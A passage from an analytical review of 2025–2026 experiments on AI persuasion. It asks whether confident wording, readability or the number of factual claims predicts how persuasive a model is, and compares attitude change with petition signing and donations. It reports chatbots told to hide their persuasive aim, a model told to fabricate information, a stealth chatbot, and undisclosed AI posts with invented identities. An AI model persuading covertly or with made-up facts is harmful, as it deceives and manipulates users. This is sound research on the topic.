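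The experiment could also have missed modest effects. Each tone comparison had 180 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations by the sample-size rule of thumb for persuasion experiments. If donations had a standard deviation of €3, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 90 cents.

Participants' impressions of the chatbot are more informative. People who rated it one point higher on competence gave €0.92 more, and those who rated it one point higher on trust gave €0.97 more. Pessimism lowered the competence rating by 0.37 points and the trust rating by 0.22. If higher ratings caused larger donations, these drops should have reduced donations by about €0.55 per person, yet the pessimistic chatbots raised at least as much money. Sad messages may also have moved people in some other way, or generous people may rate chatbots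 more highly. Either way, a style that makes a system seem more competent won't necessarily make it more persuasive.

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasively an AI's explanations were worded. Their 320 participants guessed whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations had similar lengths and reading levels, and text-analysis tools detected the intended differences in persuasive wording.

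The researchers expected people to follow the AI more often as the wording got stronger. A neutral explanation raised reliance compared with the prediction alone, but stronger wording raised it no further, and reliance seemed to taper off with the extreme version. People also took longer to decide when they saw that version. With 80 people per version, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger wording, and following a prediction about a stranger isn't the same as changing an opinion. Still, a text-based score for persuasive language would have ranked these explanations by the strength of their wording, which didn't match how often people followed the AI.

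### The rise and fall of the conviction markers

For a while, confident wording looked like a more promising predictor of persuasion than readability. The evidence came from the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader argued for the right or wrong one at random. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time. Someone who ignored the persuader would have chosen the persuader's answer about half the time, so Claude added about 17.5 points and the humans about 10. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points).

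To find out why, the researchers counted conviction markers and ran a mediation analysis, which multiplies how much a feature changes when Claude is the persuader by how much that feature predicts success when the type of persuader is held constant. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the humans did, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.4 points more compliance. The product is about 1.5 points, or a fifth of Claude's advantage.

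The other markers did not help explain the advantage. Claude used fewer boosters and fewer hedges than the humans. Using fewer hedges fits the idea of a confident style, but neither marker predicted compliance. The case for confident wording therefore rests on a list of eight words, including "absolutely", "completely" and "totally".

It also rests on very few maximizers. Claude wrote about 700 words per quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words amounts to roughly one extra over all ten questions. One extra word such as "totally" is unlikely to have produced a fifth of the advantage. More likely, maximizers accompanied something else that persuaded people, a possibility the study raises. Random assignment covers only the first step of the analysis, since nobody assigned persuaders to use more or fewer maximizers.

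DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but persuaded people less, so even within this data set, ranking the two models by maximizers would put them in the wrong order. DeepSeek's overall compliance rate was not significantly different from the humans' (62.6% against 59.3% on the question types that both groups answered). Maximizers were associated with compliance in DeepSeek's chats too, but other properties of its messages seemed to cancel the benefit.

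Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly one point per question, mostly where Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance on other questions dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The researchers suggest that a confident style may backfire once people catch the speaker in an error. If so, counting confident words in a text is not enough to predict its effect, which also depends on what the reader already knows.

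*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from June 2026, was the larger setback for confident wording as a predictor of persuasion. Six AI systems and several groups of people argued about British policy, and the AI systems again beat the humans, by 8.2 percentage points for ordinary participants and 4.6 for elite debaters. But this time they used fewer maximizers than the humans, and adjusting for maximizers, boosters and hedges did not reduce their advantage.

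| Compared with human persuaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | DeepSeek v3, quiz | Six AI systems, policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizers | more | more | fewer |
| Boosters | fewer | more | fewer |
| Hedges | fewer | fewer | fewer |
| Overall persuasiveness | higher | no clear difference | higher |

For the AI systems that won, the results for boosters and hedges each went in the same direction in both studies. Only the result for maximizers reversed, and maximizers were the only marker that had helped explain Claude's success. Using fewer hedges was not a consistent sign of an advantage, because DeepSeek also used fewer and had no clear overall advantage.

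The two studies differed in several ways, so nobody can say which difference caused the reversal. The task may matter most. A confident reply is a reasonable clue that the speaker knows which ship Darwin sailed on, but listeners have more reason to look for arguments when the question is whether a government should adopt a policy.

The policy conversations were also much longer, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information. The extra text alone can lower a density score. A message with one "absolutely" in 50 words has 2 maximizers per 100 words. If the writer adds 250 words of statistics, the density falls to 0.33 per 100 words, although the reader still sees the same "absolutely".

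The human persuaders also differed. Those in the quiz were online participants with a cash incentive, while those in the policy study included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A finding that the AI used fewer maximizers than humans therefore depends on the humans' wording as much as the AI's. Finally, most of the AI systems were newer, and developers may change a model's tone between versions for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as users' complaints about an overexcited chatbot.

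Suppose a regulator had used the quiz data to write a rule that treats a high density of maximizers as a warning sign. Applied to the policy conversations, the rule would have rated the AI systems as less persuasive than the people they beat. A reversed correlation is worse than a weak one, which would only make the rule uninformative, because officials would scrutinize the wrong models most closely and be reassured about the others.

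Refitting the rule for each generation of models wouldn't save much work. To check whether maximizers still predicted persuasion, the regulator would have to run the experiments that the style score was supposed to replace, measuring how the new models affect people.

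## The number of factual claims as a predictor of persuasion

The number of fact-checkable claims could explain why AI systems were more persuasive than people in the 2026 policy conversations, but confident wording couldn't. Once the researchers adjusted for how many of these claims each persuader made, they found no statistically significant difference between AI and human persuaders. They had reason to examine claims because Hackenburg and colleagues had found a year earlier that instructions that made a model more persuasive usually also made it state more facts.

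### Claims and persuasion under eight prompts

In the 2025 experiments, UK adults discussed a political position with a model given one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others were instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The information prompt, an instruction to use facts and evidence, worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt.

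The third experiment used two versions of GPT-4o, its successor GPT-4.5, and Grok-3 from the company xAI. These are the averages for each prompt:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Final agreement (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Free choice of strategy | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Parliamentary debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | 70.8 |
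| Moral reframing | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |

The two columns correlate at about 0.85, but there is a clear exception. When prompted to stress that other people agreed with the position, models made almost three times as many claims as with the basic prompt but were about 0.9 points less persuasive.

Across all the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion at 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The interval is wide because there were only eight prompts, and it includes both very weak and nearly perfect correlations. They also estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). That interval is much narrower, probably in part because the analysis treats results for the same prompt in different experiments as separate evidence.

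Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, they can be confident that the prompts caused the differences in both the number of claims and how persuasive the model was. But the extra claims may not have made the model more persuasive, because the information prompt also told it to use analogies, correct common misconceptions and build a logical case, and any of these could have helped.

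GPT-4o might find more claims in some writing styles than in others, so the researchers repeated the analysis with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. These ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00), which suggests the result probably isn't an artefact of the counting. But a regulator can't use the ratings instead of the claim count, because collecting them requires readers.

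### What "44% of the variation" means

Each experimental condition combined a model, a prompt, a training method, and a choice of whether to give the model personal information about the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of factual claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among models that their own developers had fine-tuned, such as GPT-4o.

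To get these figures, they predicted the average number of claims in each condition and used that prediction to explain people's final attitudes. They compared the result with a baseline that left out claims and with an upper bound that used everything they knew about the condition. If R² is the share of the variation in final attitudes that a statistical model explains, the calculation amounts to

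share explained = (R² with claims − R² of baseline) ÷ (R² of upper bound − R² of baseline)

The denominator is small because a person's final attitude depends mostly on their initial one. Suppose the baseline explains 50% of the variation in final attitudes and the upper bound explains 51%. A share of 44% then means that adding the number of claims raises the figure from 50% to 50.44%. The number of claims explains a good part of the variation due to the experimental conditions, but very little of the total variation in final attitudes.

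The claim count also misses some of what makes a model persuasive. In one training method, the researchers built a scoring model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain, so the scoring model must have been selecting replies mostly for qualities other than the number of claims.

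### More claims, but less accurate ones

The researchers counted a claim as accurate if the fact-checking model scored it above 50 out of 100, and 81% of the claims met that threshold. But most of the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. In the third experiment, the information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5.

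The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected, from the conditions alone, to be the most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average. In these conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

The evidence suggests that false claims are not what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the other conditions too, when the total number of claims was the same, more inaccurate claims were never associated with significantly more persuasion. The inaccurate claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and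 starts making them up.

If so, better-informed models might be able to persuade without becoming less accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same information prompt to GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer OpenAI model, and used the same method to check its claims. The checker rated 95.7% of them as accurate, and the chatbot still shifted people's views by about 13 points when they had no warning of its purpose.

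### Elite debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and its human persuaders were much harder to beat than online volunteers. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points relative to a control group. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points in an analysis that pools three experiments, and by 6.0 points in an analysis that compares the debaters only with the AI systems in their own experiment.

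The researchers then plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of an AI system. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The scale for claims was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

Counting only accurate claims lowered the fit to 0.75. With 13 points, some of that drop could be chance, but it agrees with the other results. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Fact-checking the claims would therefore help judge how harmful a model's persuasion is, but it wouldn't improve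 a prediction of how persuasive the model is.

The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. The researchers can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but the answer would matter to anyone designing a measure. If people are persuaded by the one argument that suits them, ten different claims should work better than ten variations on the same claim, but a simple count would score both the same.

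### Throttling the AI and coaching the debaters

The 2026 study includes two interventions that bear on whether claims cause persuasion, one on the AI systems and one on the debaters.

The AI systems lost their lead when the researchers limited them to human writing speed. The researchers delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and told the models to write about as much as a debater did. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the overall average closer to the goal. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through and the goal was 54, its new target would be 48.

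Throttling also cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI systems lost their lead when throttled, which is good evidence that their advantage depends on how much they can write and how fast. It is weaker evidence that the advantage depends on the number of claims, because length, delay and claims all changed together. A shorter message has less room for explanation as well as for facts, and a slow reply gives people more time to think of objections. The delay didn't drive people away, since the conversations lasted about as long as they did without throttling.

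Two further results support the number of claims as the explanation. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. A cleaner experiment would keep the length and the delay fixed and vary only the number of claims, for instance by comparing 55-word messages containing one claim with 55-word messages containing four.

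At 0.30 points per claim, the AI systems should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but they lost only 4.2. That would make sense if each additional claim adds less than the one before, as the logarithmic scale implies. The 2025 slope came mostly from conversations with far fewer than 37 claims, so it probably overstates the benefit of adding claims when there are already many.

The researchers brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, an increase of about 1.6 per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain was not statistically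 significant.

Someone could read this as evidence against the claim count, since the debaters made half as many claims again and were not clearly more persuasive. But 54% of a small number is still a small number. The 2025 slope predicts a gain of

1.6 claims × 0.30 points per claim ≈ 0.5 points

which is well inside the interval. The throttling result gives a larger prediction. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so each halving cost about 2.6 points. If a doubling adds as much as a halving removes, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points, which is inside the interval as well. The experiment was too small to test either prediction. Detecting a gain of 0.5 points reliably would have taken roughly 20 times as many conversations.

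The claim count does worse at predicting the difference between the coached debaters and the throttled AI systems. If the debaters' increase of 1.6 claims was 54%, they went from about 3.0 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The throttled AI systems made about 12. On the 2025 slope, 7.4 more claims should have put the AI systems ahead by 2.2 points, but the difference was 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Evidently, either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose their facts better, or the debaters persuaded people in ways unrelated to facts.

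### From averages to single messages

The R² of 0.89 was calculated from 13 averages, each with claims counted over 179 to 1,717 conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, which are much larger than the differences between conditions. The R² therefore doesn't show that counting the claims in a single message would predict how persuasive it will be.

The third 2025 experiment shows how much this matters. The average final agreement for the eight prompts has a standard deviation of only about 1.9 points. For individuals, the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives a useful comparison. Even among people who started with the same attitude, discussed the same issue and received the same information about the chatbot, final attitudes had a standard deviation of about 19 points. So even if the claim count predicted the average for every prompt perfectly, the differences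 between prompts would explain only

1.9² ÷ (1.9² + 19²) ≈ 1%

of the variation between individuals.

Counting the claims in each conversation separately might help a little, because conversations with the same prompt also differ in their number of claims. But those differences are hard to interpret, since the participants decided when to end the conversation. Someone who is warming to an argument may stay for ten turns and read 30 claims, while someone who finds it annoying may leave after two turns and six claims. The first conversation would have more claims and more persuasion, even if the extra claims had no effect.

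### From known models to a new one

A regulator is more likely to want a verdict on a whole model, and a model's average is easier to predict than one person's reaction. The trouble is that a relationship across prompts may not hold across models. These are the results for the four models in the third 2025 experiment when they all used the information prompt:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (pp) | Accurate claims |
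| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 15.4 | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 45% |

Grok-3 made by far the most claims but came third in persuasion. Suppose a regulator had tested only the other three models on people and predicted Grok-3's effect from its claim count. Adding 0.30 points to GPT-4.5's effect for each of Grok-3's 13 extra claims gives about 19.4 points, nearly 8 points too high. With the other seven prompts, Grok-3 again made the most claims and came third. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made the fewest claims and was the least persuasive of the four. The claim count may therefore separate weak persuaders from strong ones without being able to rank the strong ones.

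The good fit in the 2026 study doesn't settle whether the number of factual claims predicts persuasion. Only four of its 13 conditions are groups of human persuaders, and four random points would fit a line as well as those groups do about 6% of the time. The unthrottled AI systems all used the same prompt, in the same kind of conversation, about the same ten issues, so a new model tested in some other way could easily not fit the line.

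With the information prompt, GPT-5.6-Terra made 2.0 claims per message, while the models in the third 2025 experiment made more than three. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that GPT-5.6-Terra's count was 2.9 times the 2025 average of 0.7, and they suggest that the newer model is the most obvious explanation. But that average covers all eight prompts, and their chatbot used only the information prompt.

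GPT-5.6-Terra's conversations were also shorter, with a maximum of six turns instead of ten, and it made only about 8 claims in each. A regulator using the table above would have expected it to be less persuasive than the oldest version of GPT-4o, but it moved people by 12.6 points. Part of that is due to the design, since the researchers deliberately chose issues on which people were easy to persuade and measured the change from before to after without a non-persuasive control group, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Terra persuades people more with each claim. But it does show that a threshold set in one kind of test can't simply be applied to another.

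### The same claims with half the effect

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran that experiment mainly to find out whether people resist a chatbot when they know what it is for. They randomly divided 1,500 UK adults into three groups that talked to the same chatbot. One group got no special information, and another saw a prominent label saying the chatbot was an AI. The third saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order not to reveal its goal.

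| What people saw | Claims per message | Change in attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.00 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 1.98 | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 2.04 | 6.3 |

The chatbot's effect was half as large when people knew its purpose, though the number of claims stayed nearly the same. Any score computed from the chatbot's messages alone would not have shown the difference.

This may not be a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do, because they can test it on people who don't know its purpose. But someone who wants to know how much a deployed chatbot influences its users also needs to know what those users have been told. That can matter as much as the choice of model, since the gap between the last two groups, about 7 points, is larger than the gap between the most and least persuasive models in the 2025 table.

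### Whether the count would flag an honest answer

A rule that treats a high number of factual claims as a warning sign would flag some answers that aren't meant to persuade anyone. For example, a chatbot asked how congestion charges work might reply with a dozen accurate facts about prices, traffic and air quality.

How often this would happen is unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims in the persuasive conversations but not in the control conversations about topics like cats, dogs and phones. Their data can therefore show whether more claims go with more persuasion when a model is trying to persuade, but not whether the count could be used to distinguish persuasion from ordinary explanation.

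Even a fairly low error rate would be a problem for anyone monitoring a chatbot that millions of people use. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were attempts at persuasion, a threshold that caught 90% of them but also flagged 10% of the rest would flag 90 persuasive conversations and 990 ordinary ones, so 11 out of every 12 alarms would be false.

An evaluator who has told a model to persuade doesn't have this problem, because every conversation in the test is an attempt at persuasion. But a high score could still mean only that the model is well informed and explains things clearly, both of which users want.

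Persuasion with facts may not be bad. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks the 2025 results are good news because they show that language models have no magic words and change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. If he is right, a high claim count is a sign of the kind of persuasion that healthy public debate needs, and a regulator who discouraged it might push developers towards worse kinds.

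But accurate facts can mislead people if they are selected to support only one side. In 1,081 of the 1,448 GPT-5.6-Terra conversations that contained any claims, the checker rated every claim as accurate, but the chatbot was arguing for a fixed position and had been instructed to hide this. People who had read its instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative than people who had seen only the AI label did, although both groups had received about the same number of claims.

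Adding an accuracy check to the count would therefore clear both the honest answer about congestion charges and this chatbot. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to look at which facts the chatbot left out and what its instructions were.

### Whether a claim count is still style

The claim count is a stylistic feature in the sense that someone can compute it from a text without observing any readers. But style usually means how a writer says something, and the count measures how much the writer has to say. "The charge cut traffic by a fifth" and "The charge absolutely slashed traffic, by a fifth" differ in style but each contain one claim, while adding a second claim would change the content.

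The number of factual claims is a crude measure of content, because it doesn't reflect whether the claims are true, relevant, new to the reader or on the same side. A balanced answer with ten facts for a policy and ten against it has the same count as a one-sided answer with twenty. But the count has predicted persuasion better than tone or readability has, so its success gives little support to the idea that a persuasive model can be recognised purely by how it sounds.

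The count also depends heavily on the prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation with the information prompt and about 9 with the other prompts. Counting claims in a model's everyday output would therefore mostly measure its propensity to offer facts. To learn about its capability, an evaluator has to prompt it to produce as many relevant facts as it can.

The counts in both studies come from conversations with real people, who asked questions, raised objections and decided when to leave. A program can count the claims with almost no effort, but someone still has to talk with the AI system, so the measure takes more work than it seems to.

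## Attitudes, actions and lasting effects

The claim count predicts what people think just after a conversation, but regulators worry more about what people do later, such as voting or giving money. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only attitudes. Anyone who judges a model's danger from those results is assuming that whatever changes minds most also changes behaviour most.

### Signing a real petition

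Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this assumption in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to get the person to sign without revealing that aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants then rated the petition again and had a chance to sign it. A signature counted only if the person gave their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

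The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could also give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversations raised the average gift by 8p.

The researchers then checked whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the second had eight persuasion strategies. After the conversation, participants also rated how much they had learned.

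| Correlation across conditions | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and change in support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Learning and signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Change in support and signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |

As in the 2025 experiments, attitudes changed the most in the conditions where people learned the most. But neither learning nor attitude change was detectably related to signing.

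The information prompt also affected attitudes and signing differently. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In the second experiment, it was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for signing, at 23.7 points, let the model choose freely from all the other techniques. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act ranked second (21.2), and leading them through a series of growing commitments ranked third (20.6).

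The information prompt made models state the most facts in 2025, so a regulator who ranked the eight strategies by number of claims would probably put it at or near the top, even though it was the least effective at getting people to sign. This evidence is indirect, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared signing with people's sense of having learned something, not with the number of claims.

### How much a correlation near zero proves

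The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 and eight conditions. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Only the first interval makes a strong positive relationship between attitude change and signing unlikely.

The strategies also differed much less in their effect on signing than in their effect on attitudes. The best strategy for signing was about 1.5 times as effective as the worst, whereas the effects on attitudes ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, a factor of more than ten. When strategies work about equally well, more of the measured difference between them is random error, which no measure can predict. In the first experiment, each condition had only about 430 people, so chance would typically shift its signing rate by about 2 percentage points.

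Chance explains less in the second experiment. The test comparing the eight strategies gave a value of 22.4, whereas noise alone would give about 7, so noise accounts for roughly 7 ÷ 22.4, or 31%, of the variance in their measured effects on signing. If attitude change were measured without error and tracked signing perfectly, the observed correlation would still be about √0.69, or 0.83, far above the actual 0.18. With only eight strategies, however, a moderate relationship could still produce a correlation this low by chance.

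These correlations are across conditions, not individual people. Someone who strongly supports a petition is presumably still more likely to sign it than someone who doesn't. But the results cast doubt on using attitude change to pick the prompt or model that will get the most signatures.

The narrow range for signing is partly good news for evaluators. Testing a model with only the worst of the eight prompts for each outcome would have underestimated its largest effect on signing by about a third, but missed nearly all of its effect on attitudes.

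### Why attitudes and actions come apart

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among people who did. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. For example, someone who rates a petition 2 out of 7 might move up to 4 after hearing the facts, which is a large change in attitude but leaves them neutral, with little reason to sign. Someone who starts at 7 can't go any higher, but may not have got round to signing and need only a prompt. A robustness check suggested that the upper limit of the scale does not explain the pattern.

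Other experiments have found similar gaps. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. But their arguments against the conspiracy had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while their arguments for it had little. Measuring only average belief would have missed this difference.

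Actions can also change while understanding stays the same. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) had some of about 4,000 Americans talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget. The assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. People may already have known what to expect without knowing how to respond. A measure of how much an AI system informs people would miss this kind of influence.

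### Raising money with facts

In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, facts seem to play a bigger role in changing behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised over £824,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

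The AI was instructed to use facts, which had been the weakest approach for petitions. But the weak petition prompt specified facts about the issue, which might include how many children live in poverty, while the fundraising prompt specified facts about what a donation achieves, such as what a pound can buy. The petition study had also tested this second approach as one of its eight strategies. It did not finish in the top three, so it raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. The two results are therefore compatible, but they are a problem for the claim count, which gives a fact about poverty the same score as a fact about what a pound buys.

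The donation experiment also doesn't show that facts about impact made people give. It used one model with one prompt, so it didn't include an AI that left those facts out for comparison. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest gaps were for helping people plan and for building commitment, though people who have just been convinced may rate everything highly.

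The AI had also beaten canvassers from the same firm at changing policy attitudes, by 5.9 points, so it was the better persuader on both attitudes and donations. Attitude tests may be good enough for comparisons this broad and still fail to rank several AI systems or prompts that all work well. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that people were deciding about fractions of a pound, which may tell us little about real donations.

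### What is left after ten months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up with its participants in September 2026. After a median of 10 months, 2,782 people from the policy conversations rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

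The AI systems were still ahead of the human persuaders later, but by 1.5 points instead of 5.6. Under the sample-size formula for persuasion experiments, detecting the smaller gap takes about 14 times as many people ((5.6 ÷ 1.5)²). Testing whether a stylistic feature predicts lasting persuasion would therefore require far more participants than testing whether it predicts immediate persuasion. A feature that predicts immediate persuasion might mostly be predicting the part of the effect that disappears.

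Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

Fading matters less if the person acts before the effect wears off. A signature stays on a petition after the signer loses interest, and a campaign that persuades someone the day before an election doesn't need the effect to last until the following week. The importance of the immediate effect therefore depends on what the persuader wants and when.

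### From paid volunteers to everyone else

All of these experiments used paid participants. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is why AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. But according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and only 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

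If a campaign like this texted a million voters, 17,000 would reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 would have a long conversation. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of those who had a long conversation, the campaign would gain only 170 to 340 votes.

A company that already has millions of users wouldn't need to find an audience. Kalla (2026) tested a similar case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question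 about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The stealth effect may be zero or somewhat larger than measured. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting an effect as small as the measured one would take about 5,000 people per group, even after adjusting for people's starting attitudes. A one-point effect could still matter in a close election if a chatbot had enough users.

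Cheap text doesn't solve the problem of getting people's attention either. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but small given how little the text costs to generate.

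### Whether missing evidence counts

Tadepalli also argues from the lack of visible results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

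This evidence is weaker than it looks. Advertisements aren't conversations, so we can infer little about chatbots from the spending. An AI effect of one or two points on election results would also be hard to see, because a four-point polling error could easily hide it. OpenAI can report only on the influence operations it catches, and that first report described models that are now old.

Linch gives other reasons for caution. Published research lags behind the newest models, and experiments may not bring out everything a model can do, partly because ethics rules forbid the worst tactics. In one OpenAI test, contractors rated written arguments by GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Some replies used invented identities,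 including that of a trauma counsellor. But people on that forum ask strangers to argue with them, so the Zurich result fits the view that AI persuades well once someone has chosen to engage.

Linch still gives the apparent lack of real-world impact more weight than the experiments, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense. That seems reasonable as a judgement of AI's influence so far. It is less useful for judging what a model could do for someone who had already solved the problem of attention, such as a scammer whose victim has replied. A simple formula separates the two questions:

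people influenced = people contacted × share who engage × share of those whom the conversation influences

A model's text can provide evidence only about the last factor, and perhaps a little about the second. The first depends on money, access to platforms and existing users, so two operators with the same model could differ a thousandfold in how many people they influence.

### The chain from a text feature to harm

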